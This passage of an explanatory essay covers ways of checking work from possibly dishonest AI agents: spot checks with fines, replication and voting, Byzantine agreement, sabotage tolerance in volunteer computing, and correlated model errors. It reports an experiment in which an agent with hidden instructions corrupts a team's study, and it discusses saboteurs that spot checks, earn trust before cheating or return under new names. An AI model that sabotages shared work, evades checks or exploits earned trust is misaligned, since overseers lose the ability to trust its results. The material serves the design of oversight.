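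When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher initially agreed 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments that a researcher had discussed and felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which such a researcher's scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that experienced researchers agree 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of these pairs, and the other models did no better than chance.

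Such a verdict gives someone checking an agent's work little evidence, as the formula for updating odds shows. If a judge picks the better proposal 60% of the time, its verdict multiplies the odds that its pick is better by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. A judge who is right 77% of the time multiplies them by about 3.3. Even that is weak evidence compared with a computer's check of a proof. The figure also assumes that the researchers' preferences are correct, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have succeeded.

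The size of the gap is uncertain. Each model's margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. The 77% is an estimate because, for many pairs, no second researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs that allowed a direct comparison. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance to think. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little before answering and could not search the web.

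Some of the model's trouble may also be fixable. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. In the other 18 pairs, both proposals addressed the same question, and its overall score implies that it got only about a quarter of them right, much worse than guessing. On these pairs, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question better, despite instructions in the scoring guide not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points.

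Even with better models, researchers would still disagree. Recordings of their discussions showed that 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, which a more careful reading would fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Because of these differences, a second check by an equally careful expert may only add another opinion.

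### Checking a random sample

If checking means redoing the work, a boss who checks everything has no reason to delegate. Belenkiy and colleagues worked out how much a boss can achieve by redoing a random share of the jobs and fining contractors for wrong answers. Their model was inspired by projects such as SETI@home, which used volunteers' home computers to search radio telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial life. Some volunteers cheated to earn more credit in the project's public rankings. One altered version of the program sent back bogus results without doing any computing.

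In the model, a contractor earns a reward r for each job and pays a fine f if the boss finds the answer is wrong. Doing the job properly always gives the right answer, but there may be a shortcut that is right with probability q. For example, a contractor asked whether some radio data contains signs of alien life can answer "no" without looking and will almost always be right.

Suppose the boss checks a share c of the answers, chosen at random. It catches a contractor who takes the shortcut only if the answer is wrong, which has probability 1 − q, and the boss happens to check it. The probability of a catch is therefore

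p = c(1 − q)

The contractor keeps the reward with probability 1 − p and pays the fine with probability p, so the shortcut earns on average

r(1 − p) − fp

less whatever the shortcut costs. To make it worthless even when it costs nothing, the boss has to bring this amount down to zero or below. Rearranging gives the smallest fine that is certain to work:

f / r ≥ (1 − p) / p

Honest work is still profitable if the reward is larger than the cost of computing. A contractor who wants to make money will therefore either use a method that is accurate enough or turn the job down.

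The fine can be very large. Suppose the boss checks 10% of the answers and wants at least 90% of all answers to be right. A shortcut that gives wrong answers 10% of the time is caught with probability p = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the fine must be 0.99 / 0.01, or 99 times the reward. The boss also has to make sure that contractors can pay, so someone who wants to earn $1 needs $99 in credit before starting. Checking half of the answers would lower the fine to $19. Requiring 99% accuracy while still checking only 10% would raise it to $999, because the fine would have to deter shortcuts that are wrong only 1% of the time, which the checks catch less often.

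The boss needs such a large fine partly because it doesn't know the contractor's costs. If it knew that cheating saved 50 cents on a $1 job, the expected loss from cheating would only have to exceed 50 cents. With a 1% chance of catching the contractor, a fine of just over $49 would be enough.

The boss can reduce the fine much further by requiring a fingerprint of the intermediate steps with each answer. The fingerprint is a short string that a hash function computes from everything the program did. A contractor who skips the work can guess that there are no aliens, but has practically no chance of guessing the string. This brings q close to zero, so the probability of catching them rises from 1% to 10%, the share of answers that the boss checks. The formula then gives a fine of 9 times the reward. For this case, Belenkiy and colleagues prove a slightly stricter and simpler rule, 1/c, which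 gives 10.

The boss still has to redo one job in ten to have a fingerprint to compare, and the comparison works only if honest workers all follow exactly the same steps. If the program uses random numbers, the boss has to supply them. The method would therefore suit an agent that runs a prescribed simulation, but not one that writes a program or a report in its own way, because two honest agents would then produce different fingerprints.

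The result also assumes that contractors care about fines. A malicious contractor may only want to do damage, and can use the rewards from honest jobs to pay the fines. With fingerprints, a 10% checking rate and a fine of 10 rewards, a wrong answer loses only a tenth of a reward on average, so the contractor could send ten wrong answers for every right one and still break even on average. A fine of 50 rewards would limit wrong answers to about one in five. Belenkiy and colleagues therefore recommend setting fines well above the minimum, although larger fines also exclude honest contractors who cannot afford the deposit.

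An AI agent has no money to lose. The company that supplies it could agree to pay a penalty when the agent does bad work. This would give the company a reason to improve the agent, but it might not affect what the agent does on a given job.

Without a fine large enough to deter bad work, random checks can only detect it. A boss who checks 10% of results will miss an average of nine bad ones before catching the first, however rarely the agent produces them. That may be acceptable for a large batch of product descriptions, but not for bank transfers. The boss can do less checking by giving the same job to several contractors and checking only when they disagree, though this creates other problems.

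### When the claimant tells the checker what to find

A required check can take place without being independent. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes an observational study, published in 2021, in which Westbrook and colleagues followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave over 5,100 doses of medicine. For nearly 70% of the doses, hospital policy required an independent double-check, in which two nurses verify every step separately. Truly independent checks happened only 1% of the time. In 93% of cases, the nurses shared information as they checked. For example, the first nurse might name the drug, and the second would then look at the label expecting to see that name.

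Macquarie University's *Errors in administration of medicine* found that mandatory double-checks made no measurable difference to the error rate, which was 72 errors per 100 doses with a mandatory double-check and 71 without one. Most errors were minor, but between 11% and 13% could have caused moderate to serious harm. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which added up to more than 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital.

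These figures are weak evidence on whether independent checks work, because the nurses made so few of them. They are also less conclusive about shared checks than they appear, because only about 6% of the doses that required a double-check went without a full one, and the nurses may have had reasons for skipping those. When nurses chose to double-check a medicine that did not require it, the error rate was 29 per 100 doses, compared with 37 when they did not.

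Westbrook also reports a later experiment that did test independent checks, in which nurses prepared medicines with planted errors. Nurses were 10% less likely to notice an error when checking in pairs than when checking alone. Westbrook attributes this to social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. A second, independent check improved detection among experienced nurses, but not among those with less than five years' experience. The nurses overwhelmingly said that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward.

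Nurses can miss an error even when they check the step that contains it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses had made before the double-check and could still have corrected. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the incorrect step but had not noticed the error.

Westbrook concludes that hospitals should stop requiring double-checks and let nurses decide when a second check is worthwhile. Westbrook cites an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk medicines. Errors and deaths did not increase over 40 months and 4,417 patients.

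This may be good advice for a ward, where the nurses are honest and can usually tell when they are unsure, but a teammate that may be defecting should not decide when its own work needs checking. The finding about shared information still applies, and it matters more here because a defector can choose what to mention, while an honest nurse who names the wrong drug misleads a colleague by accident. A person checking an agent's work should therefore start from the original request and the finished result, and read the agent's explanation only after forming a view.

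### Auditors among AI agents

A small experiment suggests that AI agents can make the same mistake as the nurses. In *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?*, six agents, all running the small model GPT-5.1-codex-mini, worked together on a study of random networks that they believed would be part of a published paper. One coordinated the work, three ran simulations, one analyzed the results and wrote the report, and one audited the others. In six of the eleven runs, one agent also had private instructions that would corrupt the study, and the other five runs were controls. The role of the agent with these instructions varied between runs, and the outcomes differed by role.

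When the agent with the corrupting instructions ran simulations, the others caught the problem because they could check its data against theoretical predictions or their own calculations. Catching it did not always save the study. In one run, the agent refused to correct its data, so the team left that part out and submitted an incomplete report. In another, the agent and the coordinator wrote competing programs to overwrite each other's work.

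When the same agent did the analysis, the raw data were sound, and the errors were in the figures calculated from them, where they were harder to find. The auditor confirmed that these figures were consistent with each other and approved them. The outcome was worst when the agent was the auditor. Its teammates noticed its changes and reversed them several times, but the run still ended with the corrupted version of the data.

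In these runs the auditors tended to check that the team had documented each step and that the number of rows in the data matched. They less often asked whether a step was scientifically justified or changed the study's conclusions. The experimenter thinks this probably reflects the auditors' instructions, in which case better instructions might help. The experimenter also proposes testing whether having someone independently recalculate the final figures would catch errors in the analysis. Recalculating them from the raw data would be verification by the definition used here, but checking whether they agree with each other would not.

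Six corrupted runs with one model on one task are far too few to estimate how often any of this would happen. The order of the outcomes is plausible, though, because the closer the unreliable agent was to the final result, the less independent evidence the others had to compare it with.

### What verification cannot do

Verifying a result doesn't reveal what else a teammate did while producing it. The programmer who tests the checkout page can confirm that customers can pay, but not that the agent didn't steal their card numbers. Bob can use his map to check that Alice is leading him home, but she may meanwhile have told a burglar that his house is empty. He would need someone to watch what Alice does, or a way to keep her from learning his address, because adding checkpoints on the map would not expose the tip-off. Verification also comes too late if the work itself does the damage, as when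 an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person and then accurately reports sending it.

Verification also depends on the checker knowing what a good result looks like. People still have to decide which numbers are worth improving in the numerical tasks that frmsaul would give to untrusted AIs. Some questions are hard to turn into numbers, such as whether a safety technique that works on today's models will work on smarter ones. Suppose a company asks an agent whether to open a shop in another city, and nobody at the company knows what makes a shop succeed there. The company can verify the rents, population figures and arithmetic in the agent's plan, but it may not find out whether the plan was any good until the shop has been open for a year.

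## Replication among workers who may be dishonest

Replication compares several workers' answers to the same task, so it can work even when nobody knows what a good result looks like. If Bob has no map, he can ask three guests separately how to get to his street and take the road that most of them name. He will get home as long as at least two of them know the way and tell the truth.

The same reasoning works for any number of liars. If at most t workers are dishonest and honest workers always return the right answer, someone who collects the answers directly can accept any answer that t + 1 workers have given, because at least one of them is honest. To be sure that some answer gets that many votes, there must be t + 1 honest workers, or 2t + 1 workers in all. For example, a group that may include two liars needs five workers.

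Detecting a lie takes fewer workers than outvoting it. If a coordinator asks only two workers and they disagree, the coordinator can tell that something is wrong, but not which worker to believe.

Bob can trust the count because he does it himself. The problem is much harder when several people have to reach the same decision and each hears the answers separately, because a liar can tell them different things.

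### Agreement without a trusted party

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presented this harder problem as a story about an army besieging a city, and arbitrary faults are called "Byzantine" after its title. Lamport later wrote that a story was the best way to attract attention to a problem. He originally made the generals Albanian, but changed this after a colleague pointed out that there were Albanians outside Albania.

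The generals camp around the city and communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. A commander sends the others, his lieutenants, an order to attack or retreat. They need a method that guarantees two things:

1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

With a commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor can defeat any method. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant still has to attack, because his commander is loyal.

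Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He tells the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat, and the second truthfully reports, "He said retreat." The first lieutenant has received the same two messages as before, so he can't tell the two situations apart and has to attack here too. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant has to follow his order to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants act differently.

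Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be suspicious of informal arguments like this one because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. A rigorous proof exists in this case.

The result extends to larger armies. Suppose that some method allowed 3t generals to cope with t traitors. Three generals could then divide the 3t roles among themselves, with each playing t of them. If one of the three were a traitor, he would control only t roles, so the method would still work and three generals could cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Any method therefore needs at least 3t + 1 generals to cope with t traitors. Even approximate agreement, such as agreeing on a time of attack to within ten minutes, takes just as many.

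Four generals can cope with one traitor if each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what the commander told him and then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, the loyal ones each have two true versions and one false one. If the commander is the traitor and sends each lieutenant something different, all three end up with the same three versions, so they make the same choice, retreating if no version has a majority.

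This takes nine messages, while a commander everyone trusted would need only three. With two possible traitors, the lieutenants also have to relay what others relayed to them, so seven generals need 156 messages to settle a single order.

Signatures remove most of the difficulty. If nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter what he signed, a lieutenant can no longer misreport a loyal commander's order. The lieutenants can also catch a commander who signs two different orders by comparing them. Three generals can then cope with one traitor, and a longer version of the method works for any number of traitors. But a treacherous commander can still send everybody the same bad signed order, and all the loyal lieutenants will obey it.

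These results matter for teams of AI agents that pass work among themselves, because an agent could tell the agent that tests its code one thing and the agent that writes the report another. If every agent sends its answer directly to a person who decides, 2t + 1 agents are enough. The person must still check that all the agents received the same task. As Lamport and colleagues point out, a majority vote among computers is reliable only if all the working ones start from the same input. A dishonest agent that hands out the assignments could make honest agents disagree without altering their answers.

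### Voting and spot checks against saboteurs

Both thresholds assume a known limit on the number of dishonest workers. A project that lets anyone on the internet join can only guess what share of its workers are dishonest. In the MIT doctoral thesis *Volunteer Computing*, Sarmenta (2001) studied how such a project could protect itself against volunteers who deliberately submit false results. Ordinary error-detecting codes don't prevent this, because a saboteur can disassemble the program to learn how it computes the code, then attach a valid code to a false result.

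In Sarmenta's model, a central server divides a computation into batches of independent jobs and hands them out to volunteers' computers, called workers. A fraction f of the workers are saboteurs, and each saboteur returns a false result with probability s, independently for each job. Saboteurs don't coordinate when to cheat, but Sarmenta pessimistically assumes that if two of them cheat on the same job, their false answers match, which lets them vote together. The error rate is the fraction of accepted results that are wrong. If the server accepts everything and saboteurs always cheat, the error rate is f.

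One defense is voting, in which the server accepts the first answer that m workers have given. The error rate is then roughly

(cf)<sup>m</sup>

where c allows for the different ways in which the votes can fall. It is about 1.7 when m is 2 and approaches 4 as m grows. Because m is an exponent, each additional matching answer divides the error rate by about the same factor, and that factor is large when saboteurs are rare. If they make up 1% of workers, requiring two matching answers cuts the error rate to about 0.03%. If they make up 20%, it only falls to about 10%, and the server has to hand out each job 2.5 times on average. Even with few saboteurs, voting always at least doubles the work.

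The other defense is the spot check. In Sarmenta's version, a share q of the jobs the server hands out are checks, whose right answers it already knows or will find out. When a worker gets a check wrong, the server bans the worker and discards everything it has returned in the batch. Only a share 1 − q of the jobs are new work, so the computation takes 1/(1 − q) times as long, plus the time needed to redo discarded work. With q = 0.1, the checks alone make the computation about 11% longer.

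A saboteur that receives n jobs in a batch escapes detection with probability (1 − qs)<sup>n</sup>. Suppose n is 50 and q is 0.1. A saboteur that cheats every time has only a 0.5% chance of lasting to the end of the batch. One that cheats on 1% of jobs has a 95% chance, but does little harm. The most damaging choice lies in between, at about one job in five. Even if every saboteur makes that choice, the error rate stays below

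(1/(qne)) × (f/(1 − f))

where e is about 2.718. With f = 0.2, q = 0.1 and n = 50, this comes to (1/13.6) × 0.25, or about 1.8%. Voting with two matching answers leaves more than five times as many errors and takes more than twice as much work.

The limit exists because a saboteur has to cheat sparingly to avoid being caught. On average, each one can get at most 1/(qe) false results accepted in a batch, or about 3.7 when q is 0.1, however many jobs it does. The share of errors therefore falls only in inverse proportion to the length of the batch. To reach one error in a million by spot checks alone, each worker would have to do about 920,000 jobs per batch.

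### Combining them with a credibility score

Voting works best when saboteurs are rare, and spot checks make them rarer, so it makes sense to combine the two. Sarmenta did this with a credibility score, which estimates the probability that a result is right, given everything the server has seen so far. A result from a new worker has a credibility of 1 − f, or 80% if a fifth of workers are saboteurs. Once a worker has passed k spot checks, its results have a credibility of

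1 − (1/(ke)) × (f/(1 − f))

which is about 99.1% after ten checks. The score rises further when workers agree. If two newcomers return the same answer, its credibility is about 94%, and if two workers with ten passed checks each do so, it is about 99.99%.

The server sets an acceptable error rate and sends each job to more workers until one answer is credible enough to meet it. If the acceptable rate is 1%, the server can accept an answer from one worker that has passed ten checks. If the rate is lower, it sends the job to a second worker, and to a third if the first two disagree.

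Sarmenta, in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, tested these methods on 200 simulated workers, who did 10 batches of 10,000 jobs each. Each plotted result is an average over 100 such computations, enough to measure error rates as low as one in ten million. With credibility scores, the average error rate never exceeded the chosen limit, whatever share of jobs the saboteurs cheated on. If a fifth of the workers are saboteurs, the methods compare as follows:

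| Method | Error rate | Work, compared with accepting everything |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting everything | 20% | 1 |
| Voting, two matching answers | 10% | 2.5 times |
| Voting, six matching answers | 1.2% | 7.5 times |
| Spot checks on 10% of jobs, with bans | at most 1.8% | 1.1 times, plus redone work |
| Voting alone, to reach one error in a million | 0.0001% | more than 32 times |
| Voting and spot checks with credibility scores | 0.0001% | about 3 times |

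The figure of 32 is extrapolated, since the voting simulations stopped at four matching answers, but it agrees with the formula. The figure of 3 depends more on the assumptions, because the simulated saboteurs cheated at a steady rate and couldn't recognize a spot check, and real ones might do better.

### Quorums in volunteer computing

Most volunteer computing projects use a system called BOINC. Anderson (2018) reported in *BOINC* that about 700,000 devices were taking part in some 30 projects. Many projects have no quick way to check a result, so BOINC lets them send each job to two unrelated computers. If the results agree, the server accepts them. If not, it sends the job to a third computer and continues until enough results agree (a quorum) or it reaches a limit on the number of attempts.

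Two honest computers can return slightly different results for the same job because different processors round numbers differently. For many programs, it's enough to accept results that are within a set tolerance of each other. In most physical simulations, however, tiny differences grow until the results look nothing alike. For these, BOINC can send all copies of a job to computers with the same kind of hardware and software. This makes honest results match, but similar machines could share a fault.

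This problem is harder when two AI agents each write a program in their own way. A person could run both programs on the same inputs and check whether the outputs match.

A quorum of two at least halves the science a project can do with its volunteers' computers. BOINC therefore offers adaptive replication, in which the server counts how many of each computer's results in a row have matched another computer's. Once the count passes a threshold, the server sends only some of that computer's jobs to a second one, and the share falls toward zero as the count grows. Since most computers are consistently right, the total work falls from twice the minimum to slightly more than the minimum. Anderson writes that this can keep the error rate low even when some volunteers are malicious.

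The server keeps a separate count for each version of a program that a computer runs, because some machines are reliable on their main processor but not on their graphics processor. People who use AI agents could similarly start a new record whenever a supplier changes the model.

An earlier version of the rule appears in *Scheduling configurations updated*, a forum thread that ignasi (2009) opened for GPUGRID volunteers. The server gave each new computer an estimated error rate of 0.1, multiplied it by 0.95 after every correct result and added 0.1 after every wrong one. A new computer therefore needed 14 correct results to get below 0.05, one of GPUGRID's conditions for calling a computer reliable. One wrong result would then raise the estimate to about 0.15, and the computer would need 22 more correct results to get back below 0.05.

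Such a rule can also penalize an honest worker for someone else's mistake. One volunteer in the thread pointed out that GPUGRID had recently sent a batch of faulty jobs, which crashed within seconds and counted as errors against the computers that ran them. The volunteer had received only two of these jobs but estimated needing about 28 good results, or nine days, to become "reliable" again.

### Whether a good record justifies fewer checks

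Adaptive replication relies on the argument that a worker that has always done good work needs less checking. However, a good record is strong evidence against frequent cheating but only weak evidence against rare cheating. A worker that cheats on a share s of its jobs passes k checks in a row with probability (1 − s)<sup>k</sup>, while an honest and accurate worker always passes. Fifty passed checks therefore multiply the odds that a worker is honest rather than cheating on a tenth of its jobs by about 194. If the alternative is cheating on a hundredth of its jobs, the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.7.

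The calculation also assumes that the worker behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. If a dishonest worker can recognize checks, it will pass every one, so even a long record of passed checks is no evidence of honesty. Sarmenta describes a case in which checks are easy to recognize. When volunteers search for the one key that will decode a message, the right answer to almost every job is "not found." The server can catch someone who skips the search only by sending a job known to have something to find. It has few such jobs and must reuse them, so a saboteur can learn to spot them.

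Replicated jobs are harder to recognize as checks than invented ones because they are ordinary jobs that are also sent to another computer. The job itself doesn't reveal that a second copy exists, although volunteers could find out by comparing the jobs they receive. Researchers have found that AI models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, so anyone checking an agent should repeat some of its real work instead of giving it invented tasks.

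A patient saboteur can defeat the argument without recognizing any checks, by working honestly until the server trusts it and then cheating. Sarmenta's model leaves this out because it assumes that each saboteur cheats at a constant rate. Sarmenta acknowledges that credibility scores could make the damage worse, since the server would trust the worker most just as it began to cheat. The problem may have appeared in some simulations without bans, where error rates rose sharply when saboteurs stayed for more than about 120 jobs, though the rates remained within the server's limit. Sarmenta suspected that saboteurs were carrying over credibility from earlier batches.

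One remedy is to count only a worker's most recent checks. If the server counts at most 100 and a fifth of workers are saboteurs, no single worker's credibility can exceed about 99.9%, so a server that requires more certainty will always give the task to another worker too. Another remedy is to set a minimum checking rate. If the rate has fallen to one in a thousand, a saboteur that starts to cheat will return 999 false results on average before the server catches one, compared with nine at a rate of 10%. MilkyWay@home, a project that uses BOINC, planned to check each computer's results at a rate equal to its estimated error rate, but never less than 10%.

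This is a weakness in letting the rate approach zero, as BOINC does. It may not matter much to a project that only needs most of its millions of results to be right, since a saboteur has to do a lot of honest work before getting the chance to cheat. But an agent that has made a thousand correct payments could still empty the account with the next one.

A saboteur can also come back under a new name. Bans and bad records only work if they stay with the worker, and Sarmenta noted that anyone could open a new email account in minutes. If saboteurs leave after every l jobs and rejoin as strangers, the limit on the error rate under spot checks becomes roughly

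f/(ql)

With f = 0.2 and q = 0.1, saboteurs who stay for 50 jobs can cause an error rate of up to about 4%. If they stay for only 10 jobs, the limit is 20%, the same as without spot checks.

The server can respond by giving newcomers very little credit. Sarmenta's score for projects that can't enforce bans is 1 − f/k, which is lower than the score with bans for the same number of passed checks. In the simulations, using this score kept errors within the chosen limit, and the work needed to reach an error rate of one in a million rose only from about 3 times to about 3.5 times. Honest newcomers bear part of the burden because their early results count for little.

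An AI agent's name may mean even less than an email address. If a user catches one copy of an agent cheating and replaces it with another copy of the same model, the replacement deserves no more trust than the original.

Even an honest worker may return bad results. *Characterizing Result Errors in Internet Desktop Grids* (Kondo, Araujo and colleagues, 2006) studied about 600 computers in a real BOINC project over three months. About 35% of them returned at least one bad result, although on average only 0.2% of a computer's results were bad. A computer's error rate also tended to change over time, which makes its past results a less reliable guide to its future ones. These counts are probably too low, because the researchers could detect only files in the wrong format or with impossible values. They also couldn't tell whether an error came from a hardware fault, altered software or a malicious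 volunteer.

In the same data, banning every worker that made a mistake would have lost the project about 40% of its useful computing. A tenth of those workers produced 70% of the bad results, and banning only that tenth would have removed less than 5% of the useful computing.

A project that doesn't trust workers' records can ignore them and still use fewer workers than ordinary voting requires. In *Smart Redundancy for Distributed Computation*, Brun, Edwards and colleagues proposed a method that keeps asking workers until one answer leads by a fixed number of votes. Only the size of the lead matters, so five votes to one is as convincing as four to none. Suppose workers are right 70% of the time and the project wants about 97% of its final answers to be right. An ordinary vote needs 19 workers for every job. Waiting for a lead of four votes takes 9.4 workers on average, because most jobs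 are settled early.

Saboteurs gain nothing under this method by building up a reputation or changing their names, but it saves less than adaptive replication. Even if workers are right 99% of the time, a project that needs more certainty than that has to send every job to at least two of them. The method also assumes, as ordinary voting does, that workers fail independently.

### Why Einstein@Home kept its quorum

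Einstein@Home, which searches for gravitational waves and pulsars, rejected adaptive replication. In the project's forum thread *Quorum of one?*, a volunteer asked why it didn't follow the Clean Energy Project, which was looking for new solar cell materials and had begun to accept single results from reliable computers, with occasional random checks. A project member replied that the scientific collaboration behind Einstein@Home had discussed the idea at least twice and voted strongly against it each time.

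The reply gave several reasons for caution. One search relied heavily on graphics processors, and its share of invalid results was 20 times that of the other searches. The project's newest program had not yet proved reliable enough. Astronomers also used the results directly to decide where to look again, so mistakes mattered more than they might elsewhere.

None of these reasons involves dishonest volunteers. The project was concerned with how often results were wrong and what would happen if it accepted a wrong one. A computer's good record helps predict how often it will be wrong, but not how much damage its next error would do.

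Another volunteer suggested that some computers might still be trusted to work alone. The volunteer argued that crashes and other outright failures are easy to spot, so the project should study whether computers that finish their jobs without trouble return correct answers often enough. The proposal is sensible, but the project would have to send those computers' jobs to others as well and compare the answers. It would also have to repeat the study from time to time, because nothing checks a computer's answers while it works alone.

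## Shared errors and the limits of resampling

Asking three guests for directions protects Bob only if they don't all make the same mistake. If all three look up the route in the same app, and the app sends drivers over a bridge that closed last week, they will agree and Bob will still get lost. This is a common-cause error, a mistake that several workers make because they share its source.

A few shared errors can undo much of the benefit of voting. Suppose three agents each get 10% of answers wrong, and a person accepts the majority answer. If the agents err independently, and wrong answers always match, the majority is wrong with probability

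3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. Now suppose that half of each agent's errors strike all three at once. On 5% of tasks, all three are wrong together. On the rest, each errs independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its overall error rate at 10%. The majority is then wrong with probability

0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.053² × 0.947 + 0.053³) ≈ 0.058

or 5.8%. More agents barely help. Five agents with independent errors would produce a wrong majority in 0.9% of cases, but with shared errors the figure is 5.1%, and no number of agents can bring it below 5%.

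### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers ran into this problem when they tried to make software safer with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a computer compares the outputs. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control traffic around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the outputs differed. Many arguments for the method assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

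*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults everywhere. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of another version that had already passed several million tests.

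Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed at once on two of these. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the number expected from independent failures at about 127. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level.

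About half of the faults involved more than one program. Several students, for instance, checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. They remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. The shared faults always involved students from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

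Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several former students objected that the programming process was casual, the testing inadequate and the six-page specification too small. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments with published failure rates. The critics' main counterexample used a 64-page specification that dictated the algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ. It also counted identical faults instead of testing whether programs failed on the same inputs, which programs with different faults can also do. One of the critics had taken part in a NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving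 reliability*, whose 20 programs did not fail independently either.

Knight and Leveson had the stronger case in this argument, but they never concluded that voting was useless. In their data, a single program failed an average of about 700 times in a million cases, while a group of three failed about 40 times. That is a large improvement, but if the programs had failed independently, a group would have failed only about once.

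The difference matters most where failures must be extremely rare. American regulators expect critical systems on airliners to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

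Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected. Many programs made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

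Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three, and the highest number from 10,469 to 419. The vote could overrule one unusually bad program, but it gave the wrong answer when two of the three had made the geometry mistake.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often more than 350 models made the same errors. On one set of questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same developer matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even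 when they came from different developers.

Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are attractive to every model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this by using other models to estimate how attractive each question's wrong answers were. Pairs of models still agreed on wrong answers more often than these estimates predicted. For someone counting votes, though, shared misconceptions and misleading questions have the same effect.

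Newer models have not escaped the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. A standard formula converts such a correlation, ρ, into the number of independent judges who would provide the same amount of information:

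effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For these three judges, it comes to 1.4. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, little better than one judge alone. On 300 other pairs, about safety, the vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average judge.

A vote can also do worse than the best voter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote couldn't show which one.

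Pairwise error correlations can understate how often a whole group of models fails on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong, more than twice the rate predicted by a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations. Voting cannot produce the right answer to a problem that every model gets wrong. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, however, and better models will solve some of them.

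### Copies of the same model

Copies of one model have even more in common than different models do. Anthropic attributes this to the low variety of agents' behavior, since two copies differ only in what they have seen and in the software around them. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop." Several agents in a writing workshop, given no guidance on subject, titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission." In a group free to build anything impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents in this group could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

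Agents that behave alike can bring down a whole system. In one experiment, agents shared a queue for running jobs and had no other way to coordinate. Many of them wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner but all lose if everyone does it, the agents all defected at the same time. Agents playing competing sellers matched each other's prices to the penny even after the researchers removed their private channel.

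Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more because their backgrounds will differ. But giving three copies of an agent the same task and instructions removes most of that variation.

### What resampling can remove

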